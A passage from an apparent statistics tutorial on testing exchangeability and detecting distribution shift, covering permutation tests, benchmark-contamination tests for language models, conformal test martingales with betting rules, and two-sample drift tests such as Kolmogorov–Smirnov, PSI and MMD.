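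If the cases are exchangeable and the model stays fixed, the residuals and losses are exchangeable too, because each depends only on its own case. A low p-value for the losses is therefore evidence against exchangeability of the cases. A team that retrains its model every month can't draw this conclusion, since the losses may fall after each update even if the cases are exchangeable. Combining training cases with later ones also invalidates the conclusion, because a model usually has lower losses on the cases it was fitted to.

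Residuals and losses require labels. According to MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing*, a documentation page for a conformal prediction library, the labels can arrive late and need not cover every case, as long as the labelled batch is representative. For example, a loan default can become known after three months but a full repayment only after years, so the first labels to arrive will include too many defaults. The tester should wait until all the loans from a period have labels, then order them by the date the bank made them.

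### Detecting benchmark questions in training data

Permutation tests can also detect contamination, the presence of a benchmark's public test questions in a language model's training data. Contaminated questions are not exchangeable with new ones, so the model's accuracy on them poorly predicts its accuracy in use.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for whether a model was trained on a benchmark, based on the order in which the benchmark's publishers listed the questions. A language model gives a probability to any text, including the whole benchmark as one long document. If the questions are exchangeable and the model is independent of them, the published order should get no more probability than a random shuffle. A model that saw the file in training may have memorised which question follows which, and would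 then give the published order a higher probability. Unusually, the test assumes that the questions are exchangeable and tries to reject the model's independence from them.

The plain permutation test would need billions of shuffles to reach a p-value of one in a billion, and the published order would have to beat nearly all of them. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the benchmark into $r$ blocks of consecutive questions, called shards, and compute for each shard

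$$s_i=\log p(\text{published order})-\text{average of }\log p(\text{shuffled order}).$$

A t-test then checks whether the average $s_i$ is above zero. Its p-values can be very small with a few dozen shuffles per shard, but they are only approximately valid, and the proof assumes the questions are i.i.d.

To measure the test's power, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions each. They shuffled each set first, so that its order carried no information. The p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48 for the three sets that appeared once in the training data, and below $10^{-10}$ for the seven that appeared at least ten times. In another experiment, the test detected some sets that appeared twice, but it was reliable only for sets that appeared about four times or more.

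Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, which they consider borderline given the number of tests. As a control, they used BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. For 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects, the test flagged either BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Since neither model could have seen the questions, the order of the questions in those parts is probably informative even without contamination.

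The main weakness of the method is that it can flag a model that has never seen the benchmark. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied it to seven models and seven benchmarks and flagged 45 of the 49 pairs, but they did not report results for a model that could not have seen the benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If these are next to each other in the file, any competent language model will give the published order more probability than a shuffle, whether or not it has seen the file.

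Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, did use such controls. They tested four models that answer questions about medical images on three benchmarks, with 10,000 shuffles. Two of the twelve p-values were below 0.01. One was 0.002, for LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. But BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions, had a p-value of 0.0016 on the same benchmark. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the published order, which seems to group questions by source. The other low p-value was 0.0005, for Qwen2.5-VL on the SLAKE benchmark, where neither of two control models had a similarly low p-value.

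On a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five tested models had p-values below 0.003 and BLIP-2 had a p-value of 1.000. Xu and colleagues count this as a clean control and the strongest evidence that the method works in medicine. But a p-value of 1.000 is itself suspicious. Unless there were many ties, practically every shuffle got a higher probability than the published order, which is about as unlikely under exchangeability as a p-value of 0.0005. The published order may therefore affect the probability even for a model that was not trained on OmniMedVQA, in which case the other five p-values do not prove contamination.

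The test can also miss contamination. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, trained LLaMA-2-70B on known shares of six benchmarks, replacing the original answers with worked solutions. The p-value for MMLU was 0.81 after training on all of its test questions. It was 0.07 for the test questions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems), none of which they had used. Samuel and colleagues ran the test on only 100 questions per benchmark, with 25 shuffles, and preserved the original order only in groups of four. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the full-sized test, but it shows that rewriting the answers and breaking up the order can hide contamination. They couldn't run the test on GPT-4 or Claude 3 because the necessary probabilities weren't available.

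Missed contamination matters most when researchers use the permutation test to select clean benchmarks. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) used the test with a threshold of 0.05, alongside two other methods, to find uncontaminated model-benchmark pairs among 14 models and four benchmarks. A false alarm only removes a usable pair, but the test would probably miss a benchmark that appeared once in the training data.

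Oren and colleagues recommend that publishers shuffle their benchmarks before release and announce that they have done so. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the shuffling of training data, which most developers already do, to test whether one model derives from another. Language models remember recent training examples better than earlier ones, so a derived model should give higher probabilities to examples from late in the original model's training. Because the training order was random, an unrelated model's probabilities can be correlated with it only by chance, whatever the examples contain. The p-value was about $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six of the more than 40 models tested that derive from the open Pythia and OLMo families.

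### Limits in deployment

A permutation test of a deployment log requires timestamps, because the log's order may differ from the order in which the cases arrived. The test can't detect drift if someone has shuffled the log, and it will reject exchangeability if a database has sorted the log by customer or outcome, even if the cases arrived in random order.

Repeated testing inflates the false-alarm rate. If a team runs a two-sided test on the number of switches in the whole log after every 1,000 cases, at the 5% level, about 19% of exchangeable logs will have produced at least one false alarm by the tenth test. A team that tests a separate batch every week could lower its threshold to 0.05/52, but it would then need at least 1,039 shuffles to reach that threshold, and small violations would be harder to detect. Conformal test martingales remain valid under continuous monitoring.

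A permutation test cannot detect a shift that happened before the log's first case, as with the red wines, unless the tester adds reference cases to the start of the log. Changing the statistic or using more shuffles does not remove this limit.

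## Conformal test martingales: testing exchangeability as data arrive

A conformal test martingale is a test of exchangeability that a team can check after every case without raising its false-alarm rate. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets repeatedly that the order of the cases carries information. If the cases are exchangeable, she is unlikely ever to become rich, so the team treats great wealth as evidence against exchangeability. For each new case, the procedure is:

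1. Compute a score for the case, such as the model's error.
2. Rank the score among all scores so far and convert the rank to a conformal p-value between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the gambler's wealth by a factor that depends on the p-value, according to a bet that she chose before seeing it.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

### From scores to p-values

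If $\alpha_i$ is the score of case $i$, the conformal p-value of case $n$ is

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n:\alpha_i<\alpha_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i\le n:\alpha_i=\alpha_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model predicts delivery times, and the score is the actual time minus the predicted time. The first four scores are 3, −2, 5 and 1 minutes, and the fifth is 4. Three of the five scores are lower than 4 and one (the new score itself) is equal to it, so $p_5=(3+\theta_5)/5$, a random value between 0.6 and 0.8. If the sixth delivery is half an hour late, its p-value will be above 0.83. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a conformal p-value can be suspicious at either end, because a run of high values is as unlikely as a run of low ones.

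Under exchangeability the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. To see why, take three cases with different scores. All six orders are equally likely. The second score has rank 1 or 2 among the first two, and the third has rank 1, 2 or 3 among all three. Each of the six combinations of ranks comes from exactly one order, so the combinations are also equally likely, and neither rank helps predict the other. The same argument works for any number of cases, since $n$ scores have $n!$ orders and $1\times2\times\dots\times n$ combinations of ranks. The random number $\theta_n$ then spreads each rank evenly over an interval of width $1/n$.

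Like a permutation test of losses, a conformal test martingale fails if the model learns from each case before scoring the next. To avoid this, the tester can either freeze the model or recompute all the scores after each case in a way that treats every case alike.

### Betting and Ville's inequality

Before case $n$, the gambler chooses a betting function $f_n$ that is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Her wealth then changes from $S_{n-1}$ to

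$$S_n=S_{n-1}\,f_n(p_n).$$

If $p_n$ is uniform and independent of the earlier p-values, the expected value of $S_n$ is $S_{n-1}$, whatever she has seen so far. This is what makes the wealth a martingale. A common choice of bet is

$$f(p)=1+\eta\,(p-0.5),$$

where $\eta$ is between −2 and 2. A positive $\eta$ is a bet on high p-values and a negative one is a bet on low p-values. With $\eta=1$, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. If deliveries suddenly become slower and every p-value is 0.9, the wealth is 1.4 after one case, 5.4 after five and 14.8 after eight. At the ninth case it reaches 20.7, which is enough for an alarm at $\alpha=0.05$.

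The false-alarm rate follows from Ville's inequality, which holds for any test martingale:

$$P(\text{there is an } n \text{ with } S_n\ge c)\le\frac1c.$$

Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as her wealth reaches $c$. Because the bets are fair, her expected wealth when she stops is still at most 1. If she reached $c$ with probability above $1/c$, her expected wealth would exceed 1, so that probability is at most $1/c$. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5% with a threshold of 20 and at most 1% with a threshold of 100, however long the stream runs.

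The drawback of this guarantee is that the wealth usually falls while nothing is wrong. With $\eta=1$ and uniform p-values, the expected wealth stays at 1 only because a few runs reach very high wealth. In a typical run, the wealth shrinks by about 4.4% per case and is around 0.011 after 100 cases. If the p-values then jump to 0.9, the wealth takes 23 cases to reach 20, instead of the nine it would take from a wealth of 1.

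### Betting rules

A gambler who always uses $\eta=1$ wins if the scores rise and loses if they fall. The tester rarely knows the direction of a change in advance, so practical betting rules adapt to it using earlier p-values.

A plug-in rule estimates the distribution of the p-values so far and bets that the next one will follow it. If 60% of the earlier p-values were above 0.5, a simple plug-in bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2 when the next is above 0.5 and by 0.8 when it is below. If 60% is the true frequency, this bet grows the wealth as fast as any bet on the two halves can, but the wealth still takes about 150 cases to reach 20. Other rules keep the straight-line bet and adjust only $\eta$ after each case, moving it in the direction that would have earned more.

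The Simple Jumper, which Vovk and colleagues use, divides the money equally among three accounts. One account bets with $\eta=1$, one bets with $\eta=-1$, and one does not bet. Before each case, the Simple Jumper moves 1% of the money in each account into a common pot and splits the pot equally among the three. Most of the money collects in the account that has been winning, but the others keep enough to recover if the direction of the change reverses. When every p-value is 0.9, the total passes 20 at the thirteenth case, four cases later than it would for a gambler who knew the direction from the start.

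The Simple Jumper's bets are all straight lines, so its wealth grows only if the p-values are high or low on average. Suppose a model's errors become larger in both directions, and the signed errors produce p-values that alternate between 0.05 and 0.95, so their mean is still 0.5. The bet with $\eta=1$ multiplies the wealth by 0.55 and then by 1.45, a loss of about 20% per pair, and the bet with $\eta=-1$ loses the same amount.

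Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, adds curved bets to the Simple Jumper. They use the shifted Legendre polynomials, a sequence of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that begins with

$$\tilde P_1(p)=2p-1,\qquad \tilde P_2(p)=6p^2-6p+1.$$

Every polynomial after the constant one averages zero, so $1+\epsilon\tilde P_k(p)$ is a fair bet for any $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1. With $k=1$ it is the straight-line bet. With $k=2$, a positive $\epsilon$ increases the wealth when p-values are near 0 or 1, and a negative $\epsilon$ increases it when they are near 0.5. In the alternating example, the $k=2$ bet with $\epsilon=0.5$ multiplies the wealth by 1.36 every time, so the wealth passes 20 at the tenth case. The $k=3$ bet suits lopsided changes.

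Using several polynomials at once raises a practical problem. With five possible strengths for each of four polynomials there are 625 combinations, and the one that turns out to be right receives only a tiny share of the starting money. Hallberg Szabadváry's solution is to learn the strength of each polynomial separately and then multiply the bets together. He tested the method on 6,497 wines in four different orders, using the first 1,599 wines as an initial sample. These are the gambler's final wealths:

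| Order of the wines | Straight-line bets | First three polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | $10^{-8.4}$ | $10^{-19.1}$ |
| Red, then white | $10^{39.4}$ | $10^{49.3}$ |
| White, then red | $10^{32.4}$ | $10^{38.3}$ |
| Original file | $10^{56.2}$ | $10^{88.9}$ |

The original file also lists the red wines before the white ones, and its higher values show that the order within each colour is informative too.

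The losses on shuffled data, shown in the top row, are more serious than Hallberg Szabadváry suggests. He calls them modest, but a gambler who is down to $10^{-19}$ has to multiply her money by $10^{21}$ before she can raise an alarm at 100. He offers a good remedy, which is to split the starting money among five versions of the rule with different rates of sharing. In one version, the accounts share everything before each bet, so their bets cancel out and its wealth stays constant. The total therefore never falls below a fifth of the starting wealth.

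The curved bets helped less in a separate experiment that measured how soon the alarm came after a switch from white to red wines. Adding the second polynomial reduced the median delay from 86 to 83 cases with an alarm threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 cases with a threshold of one million.

### Deciding when to retrain

Vovk and colleagues designed their method to tell a team when to retrain a model. They randomly split their 3,299 white training wines into three parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other two, then ran a martingale on the scores of the held-back part followed by those of the test wines. If the team retrains as soon as any of the three martingales reaches 100, the probability of ever retraining on a false alarm is at most 3%. The wealth declined throughout when the test wines were white, but when they were red, it began to rise sharply soon after the first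 red wine and reached about $10^{70}$ with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

To compare different scores, they repeated a simpler version 1,000 times, with 1,000 white wines for training, 1,000 more white wines at the start of the stream and then 1,000 red ones. The table gives the number of red wines before the wealth reached 100:

| Score | Median delay | Middle half of runs |
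|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 26–32 |
| Signed error, neural network | 55 | 44–72 |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 | 56–87 |
| Absolute error, neural network | 88 | 62–143 |
| Signed error, support vector regression | 156 | 100–294 |
| PIT value, random forest | 199 | 133–375 |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 | 131–538 |
| Absolute error, support vector regression | 720 | 300 to no alarm |

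The choice of score matters far more here than the choice of betting rule did. Signed errors work better than absolute ones because a model biased on red wines makes errors mostly in one direction, and taking the absolute value discards that direction. Of the models Vovk and colleagues tried, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines, and its signed errors gave the quickest alarm among the error-based scores.

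The quickest score of all ignores the labels and measures only how unfamiliar the inputs are. It would raise the same alarm for a model that predicted red wines perfectly well. Vovk and colleagues regard it as an advantage of error-based scores that they stay quiet when the model copes with new inputs, since the team then has no reason to retrain. (Weighted martingales allow for some changes in the inputs explicitly.)

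A martingale that has run for a long time without a change loses most of its wealth. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues with uniform p-values, the median wealth of the Simple Jumper after a million cases was $10^{-1720}$, which means that it halves about every 175 cases. They therefore add two older methods for detecting changes. The CUSUM statistic is

$$\gamma_n=\max_{i<n}\frac{S_n}{S_i},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \gamma_n=\frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}}\max(\gamma_{n-1},1).$$

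The CUSUM statistic is the wealth of a gambler whose sponsor tops up the account to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic replaces the maximum in CUSUM with a sum, which corresponds to a sponsor who adds 1 before every bet.

With money coming in from outside, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and both statistics will eventually raise a false alarm. Instead, the average number of cases before a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least the threshold. For the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, this follows because the sponsor has paid in $n$ units after $n$ cases, so the expected wealth is $n$, and reaching a threshold of $c$ takes at least $c$ cases on average. In simulations with a threshold of one million, the false alarm came after 1.125 million cases on average, but half of the false alarms came before 781,000. A team that retrains only when the alarm is raised therefore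 can't plan its retraining dates, even if the data never change.

Vovk and colleagues also propose a fixed schedule for teams that need to plan. If a model should last a million cases, the team retrains early only if at least two of the three martingales reach 100 or at least two of the three CUSUM statistics reach 400,000. Each statistic has at most a 1% probability of reaching its threshold by chance, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03 in each set of three. The probability that at least two do is then at most 1.5% for each set, so the probability of retraining early by chance is at most 3%.

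In the wine comparison, the three methods had almost the same median delays, although their thresholds were 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and one million for Shiryaev–Roberts. The plain martingale's lower threshold gave it little advantage because the Simple Jumper has typically fallen to about 0.02 after 1,000 white wines. It must then grow by a factor of about 5,000 to reach 100, which is not far from the growth that CUSUM needs. With a longer period before the change, the plain martingale would be slower than the other two methods.

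Morning deliveries differ from evening deliveries for reasons unrelated to whether the model is out of date. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases to the test in shuffled batches, so that such patterns do not trigger an alarm. With one batch per day, the test is unaffected by the time of day but can still detect a change from one week to the next.

### Why the gambler may not look at the data

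*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for binary sequences, the gambler can't detect broken exchangeability by betting on the cases themselves instead of on their ranks. If she sees the full data and her bets are fair under every exchangeable distribution, her wealth can't change.

The reason is simple for coin tosses. Before the next toss, the gambler chooses a factor $a$ for heads and a factor $b$ for tails. If the coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, the bet is fair when

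$$\theta a+(1-\theta)b=1.$$

The hypothesis that the tosses are i.i.d. allows every value of $\theta$, and any sequence of earlier tosses is possible under every value strictly between 0 and 1, so the equation must hold for all of these values. With $\theta=0.2$ and $\theta=0.8$ it gives $0.2a+0.8b=1$ and $0.8a+0.2b=1$. The only solution is $a=b=1$, which means not betting. Ramdas and colleagues show that allowing bets that lose money on average does not help, because the wealth can then fall but never rise.

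Ranks avoid the problem because their distribution is the same for every exchangeable sequence. A bet on a conformal p-value only has to be fair under the uniform distribution, whatever $\theta$ is. But this works only if each bet depends only on earlier p-values. Suppose the first delivery is two hours late. Its p-value is $\theta_1$, a random number independent of the delay. A gambler who saw the delay would bet that the second delivery will rank lower, and would make money on average even though the deliveries are exchangeable.

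The ranks lose surprisingly little information. Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, simulated 10,000 binary outcomes, with a probability of a one of 0.1 in the first half and 0.4 in the second. His benchmark was the probability of the data under the true model divided by their highest probability under any i.i.d. model, which came to $10^{258.9}$. A conformal martingale designed with knowledge of the true model reached $10^{255.8}$, and one designed without knowledge of the probabilities or the time of the change reached about $10^{195}$. The gambler in the second martingale keeps most of her money out of play at first and gradually spreads it over many bets.

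Ramdas and colleagues take another approach that lets the tester use the full data. It relies on an e-process, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, whenever the tester decides to stop. As with a martingale, raising an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$ gives a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. One way to construct an e-process is to assign a separate gambler to every possible coin, have each bet only against her own coin, and track the wealth of the poorest. If the tosses come from one of the coins, the gambler who bets against that coin has an expected wealth of 1, and the poorest gambler can't have more than she does.

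Their e-process for binary outcomes has the form

$$R_n=\frac{\text{average probability of the outcomes under Markov models}}{\hat\theta^{\,s}(1-\hat\theta)^{n-s}},$$

where $s$ is the number of ones and $\hat\theta=s/n$. A Markov model gives the next outcome a probability that depends on the last one. The denominator is the probability under the coin that fits best, which is what makes its gambler the poorest. For the twenty outcomes with 7 errors, the numerator is $1.54\times10^{-5}$ and the denominator $2.38\times10^{-6}$, so $R_{20}\approx6.5$. That is not enough for an alarm at the 5% level, whereas the permutation test on the number of switches gave a p-value of 0.002. The permutation test has the advantage of a fixed sample and a statistic chosen for clusters, while the e-process remains valid if the tester looks after every outcome and has to allow for many different Markov models.

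Ramdas and colleagues prove that if the outcomes follow a Markov model but are not exchangeable, the e-process will eventually raise an alarm. They also point out that no test can detect every violation. For example, if only the first toss comes from a different coin, the sequence is not exchangeable, but later tosses provide no further evidence of this.

The e-process works only for binary data or a small number of categories. Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, propose a method that also works for continuous values. The gambler receives the cases in pairs. She learns which two values a pair contains, but not their order, and then bets on the order. Under exchangeability both orders have probability 1/2 regardless of the distribution, so the same bet is fair under every distribution in the null hypothesis. If she estimates from earlier data that the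 observed order had probability $\hat L$, her wealth is multiplied by $2\hat L$. If the two values are equal, she does not bet.

This is a serious limitation for binary data. If we divide the twenty outcomes into ten pairs, only the fourth contains both a 0 and a 1, so the gambler can bet only once and at best double her money. If each outcome repeats the previous one with probability 0.8, even a gambler who knows this needs about 155 outcomes to reach 20 by betting on pairs. If she also knew that the null hypothesis was a fair coin, she could bet on every outcome and would need about 16.

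Saha and Ramdas prove that the wealth of their test grows exponentially whenever binary data follow a Markov model that isn't i.i.d., apart from some extreme cases. They extend the result to continuous data and more general dependence. They note that nobody had proved a comparable result for conformal test martingales.

### Betting against a model's own probabilities

The same bets work against any numbers that should be independent and uniform. A forecaster's PIT values have this property when its probabilities are correct, so a tester can feed them to a betting rule in place of conformal p-values. An alarm then means that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong, not that exchangeability has failed.

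This can expose a model that passes every coherence check, such as Laplace's rule. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, the rule's randomised PIT values fall below 0.5 for every 0 and above 0.5 for every 1. Suppose a gambler always bets that the next value will fall in the opposite half from the last one, multiplying her wealth by 1.5 if she is right and by 0.5 if she is wrong. She wins every bet from the second outcome onwards, so a starting wealth of 1 grows to 25.6 after the ninth outcome. The Simple Jumper would lose money on the same values, because it has no bet on alternation.

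*Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2026) uses test martingales to monitor Context Tree Weighting, a Bayesian method that predicts the next symbol by averaging many models with different amounts of memory. Its guarantees for long sequences can fail when none of these models describes the data source. The martingales bet on both the predictor's own p-values and conformal p-values. One betting rule is a Transformer neural network, which can in principle learn patterns such as alternation from earlier p-values. According to the paper, the martingales can distinguish constant errors in the predicted probabilities from hidden dependence over time, and an alarm can trigger a correction of the predictor.

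### Streams that shifted before the first case

A conformal test martingale compares new cases only with earlier ones in the same stream. If the stream contains only shifted cases, like the red wines on their own, the p-values are uniform and the gambler's expected winnings are zero.

In simulations of a two-class problem, the classifier was the best possible one for data in which 25% of cases belonged to class 1. In the deployed stream the share was 75%, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. In 50 runs where the stream contained only shifted data, the wealth did not grow. In another 50 runs, where the stream began with 100 cases from the original distribution, the wealth sometimes grew after the shift, but only a small fraction of the runs raised an alarm.

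A hundred old cases are therefore better than none but may not be enough. Vovk and colleagues put about 1,100 white wines before the red ones. The number of old cases matters because the test compares new cases with them for as long as it runs, and each new case then joins the comparison set.

### New cases join the comparison pool

Suppose a stream has 300 cases from the old distribution, and then every new score is higher than all the old ones. The first new case ranks highest and has a p-value close to 1. But later cases also compete with the earlier new ones, among which they rank in the middle on average. After $m$ new cases, the mean p-value of the next one is about

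$$\frac{300+m/2}{300+m}.$$

It falls to 0.75 after 300 new cases and 0.625 after 900. If the stream continued indefinitely, it would approach 0.5, the value expected if nothing had changed.

In this extreme example the loss is harmless, because a gambler with $\eta=1$ would multiply her money by about 1.5 per case and go from 1 to 20 after eight new cases. The loss matters more when the shift is weak. If a new score exceeds a random old one only 60% of the time, the mean p-value starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.55 after 300 new cases and 0.525 after 900. Over those 900 cases the p-values exceed 0.5 by a total of about 42, compared with 90 if the pool had contained only old cases. If the pool had started with 100 old cases, the total would be about 23.

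Vovk and colleagues saw this effect in some of their wine runs, where the martingale's wealth stopped growing partway through the red wines because the new distribution no longer looked unusual. A slow drift is even harder to detect because each case differs only slightly from the recent ones already in the pool. In the two-class simulations, the martingales consistently detected only sharp changes.

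Part of this loss is unavoidable in any test of exchangeability. Vovk's benchmark for binary data does not use ranks, but its growth also slows after the change, because a single coin with an intermediate bias fits the combined data increasingly well as new outcomes accumulate. To keep the evidence growing, the tester has to test the narrower hypothesis that new cases follow the same distribution as a reference sample.

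### A fixed reference sample

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, test this hypothesis by ranking every new case only among $n$ reference cases. The new p-value is

$$\hat p_t=\hat F_0(X_t),$$

the share of reference scores that are no higher than the new score $X_t$. New cases never join the pool, so the mean p-value stays where the shift has put it.

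Applying the usual bets to these p-values would produce too many false alarms, because any peculiarity of the old sample affects every new case and a gambler will learn to profit from it. Lis found this when ranking new errors among a fixed set of old ones. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, the uncorrected martingale exceeded the intended 5% false-alarm rate even with large reference samples.

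Their correction uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of a sample can be from the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is nowhere greater than

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 500 reference cases and $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon$ is 0.061. Shaer and colleagues subtract the largest profit that an error of this size could produce:

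$$f(\hat p)=1+\eta\,(\hat p-0.5)-|\eta|\,\epsilon.$$

If there is no shift and the reference sample is within the limit, the mean of $\hat p$ is between 0.439 and 0.561. The average profit before the correction is then at most $0.061\,|\eta|$, and the correction removes it. (In practice, they also smooth and rescale the bet, and they learn $\eta$ from earlier p-values.)

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the team draws a reference sample for which the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, the overall probability of a false alarm can be almost 10%, so a team that wants at most 5% overall must choose smaller values.

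In return, Shaer and colleagues can prove that if the shift moves the mean of $\hat p$ away from 0.5 by more than $\epsilon$, the test will raise an alarm with probability one. The expected delay grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance beyond $\epsilon$. They believe this is the first such result for a conformal test martingale. For the weak shift with a mean p-value of 0.6, 500 reference cases give a $\Delta$ of 0.039. With about 2,000 cases, $\epsilon$ falls to 0.03 and $\Delta$ rises to 0.07, which cuts the expected delay to roughly a third.

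Below $\epsilon$ the gambler has no reason to expect a profit. If scores are normally distributed, 500 reference cases are too few to reliably detect a rise in the mean score of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation. A test with a growing pool has no such fixed limit, though it may also miss a shift this small. Because its bet is a straight line, the conditional martingale, like the Simple Jumper, is weak against changes that leave the mean p-value at 0.5.

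In simulations with 1,000 reference cases, the conditional martingale detected sudden and gradual shifts in the mean faster than a standard one that started with the same 1,000 cases in its pool. Shaer and colleagues also found that pairwise betting was much slower than both martingales on a series in which each value depended on the one before. That comparison was not quite equal, because the series had almost twice the variance of the reference sample and pairwise betting did not use the reference sample.

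They then tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and snow. The score was the entropy of an image classifier's predicted probabilities, which measures how undecided the classifier is and requires no labels. With at least 500 undamaged reference images, the conditional martingale raised alarms sooner than the standard one. The advantage grew with the size of the reference sample and was largest for blur and weather effects, which change the scores most. With 100 reference images, the correction was so large that the standard martingale did better. Nine of the conditional martingale's 150 runs ended without an alarm after 37,500 damaged images, compared with four for the standard one.

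The correction also makes wealth decay worse, because each bet now loses wealth on average when there is no shift. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by not betting when the learned $\eta$ is between −0.1 and 0.1. This improved both martingales in their simulations, but raising the threshold to 0.2 slowed detection because the gambler missed the start of the shift.

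## Comparing deployment data with a reference sample

The conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues compares new cases one at a time with a fixed reference sample. Many monitoring programs instead collect a window of new cases, say 100, and compare the whole window with the reference sample. If the $n$ reference cases come from a distribution $p$ and the $m$ new cases from a distribution $q$, the null hypothesis is $p=q$. The main tests are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart.

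Teams usually apply these tests to inputs or model outputs, so they don't have to wait for labels. But these tests can miss concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of fraudsters who change their methods while their transactions keep the same distribution.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on features and scores

The two-sample version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one number per case, such as a single feature or the model's score, and compares the new cases with the reference sample instead of a uniform distribution:

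$$D=\max_v\big|\hat F_{\text{ref}}(v)-\hat F_{\text{new}}(v)\big|.$$

Suppose 30% of 1,000 reference loan applicants are under 30, compared with 45% of 100 new ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic $D$, the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative age distributions, is then at least 0.15. The 5% threshold for samples of size $n$ and $m$ is about $1.36\sqrt{1/n+1/m}$, which is 0.14 here, so the test raises an alarm.

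A model with 14 features needs 14 tests. Testers often divide the 5% level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). This is valid however the features are related, but it raises the threshold for $D$ from 0.14 to 0.19, so the change in the applicants' ages no longer triggers an alarm.

Testing features separately can't reveal a change in how they are related. In a heating system, the temperatures of two pipes may normally rise together. If a valve fails and one pipe now cools as the other warms, each pipe's temperatures can still have the same distribution as before, in which case neither test will detect the change.

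Credit analysts often use the population stability index (PSI). It divides a feature's range into bins and computes $\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\ln(q_b/p_b)$, where $q_b$ and $p_b$ are the shares of new and reference cases in bin $b$. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2, whatever the sample size. With ten equally filled bins, the index averages about 0.2 for a batch of 50 cases even if the feature's distribution hasn't changed, and about 0.02 for a batch of 500.

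Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches at random from a census dataset with 14 features. With 50 cases a day, the PSI rule raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases it did so on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged at most 0.4 days at any batch size, although a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should average 1.5, possibly because the batches came from the same dataset as the reference sample. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

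### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is $\kappa(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\sigma)$, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones. The estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j).$$

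The first two terms are the average similarities within each sample, and the third is twice the average similarity between the samples. Suppose the reference cases are 0 and 1, the new cases are 2 and 3, and $\sigma=2$. The similarity is 0.61 within each sample and averages 0.22 between them, so the estimate is 0.77. If the reference cases are instead 0 and 2 and the new cases are 1 and 3, the estimate is −0.64. The estimate can be negative because it omits each case's similarity to itself.

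The tester sets the threshold with a permutation test that shuffles cases between the two samples. With a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any change in the inputs, including the one in the heating pipes.

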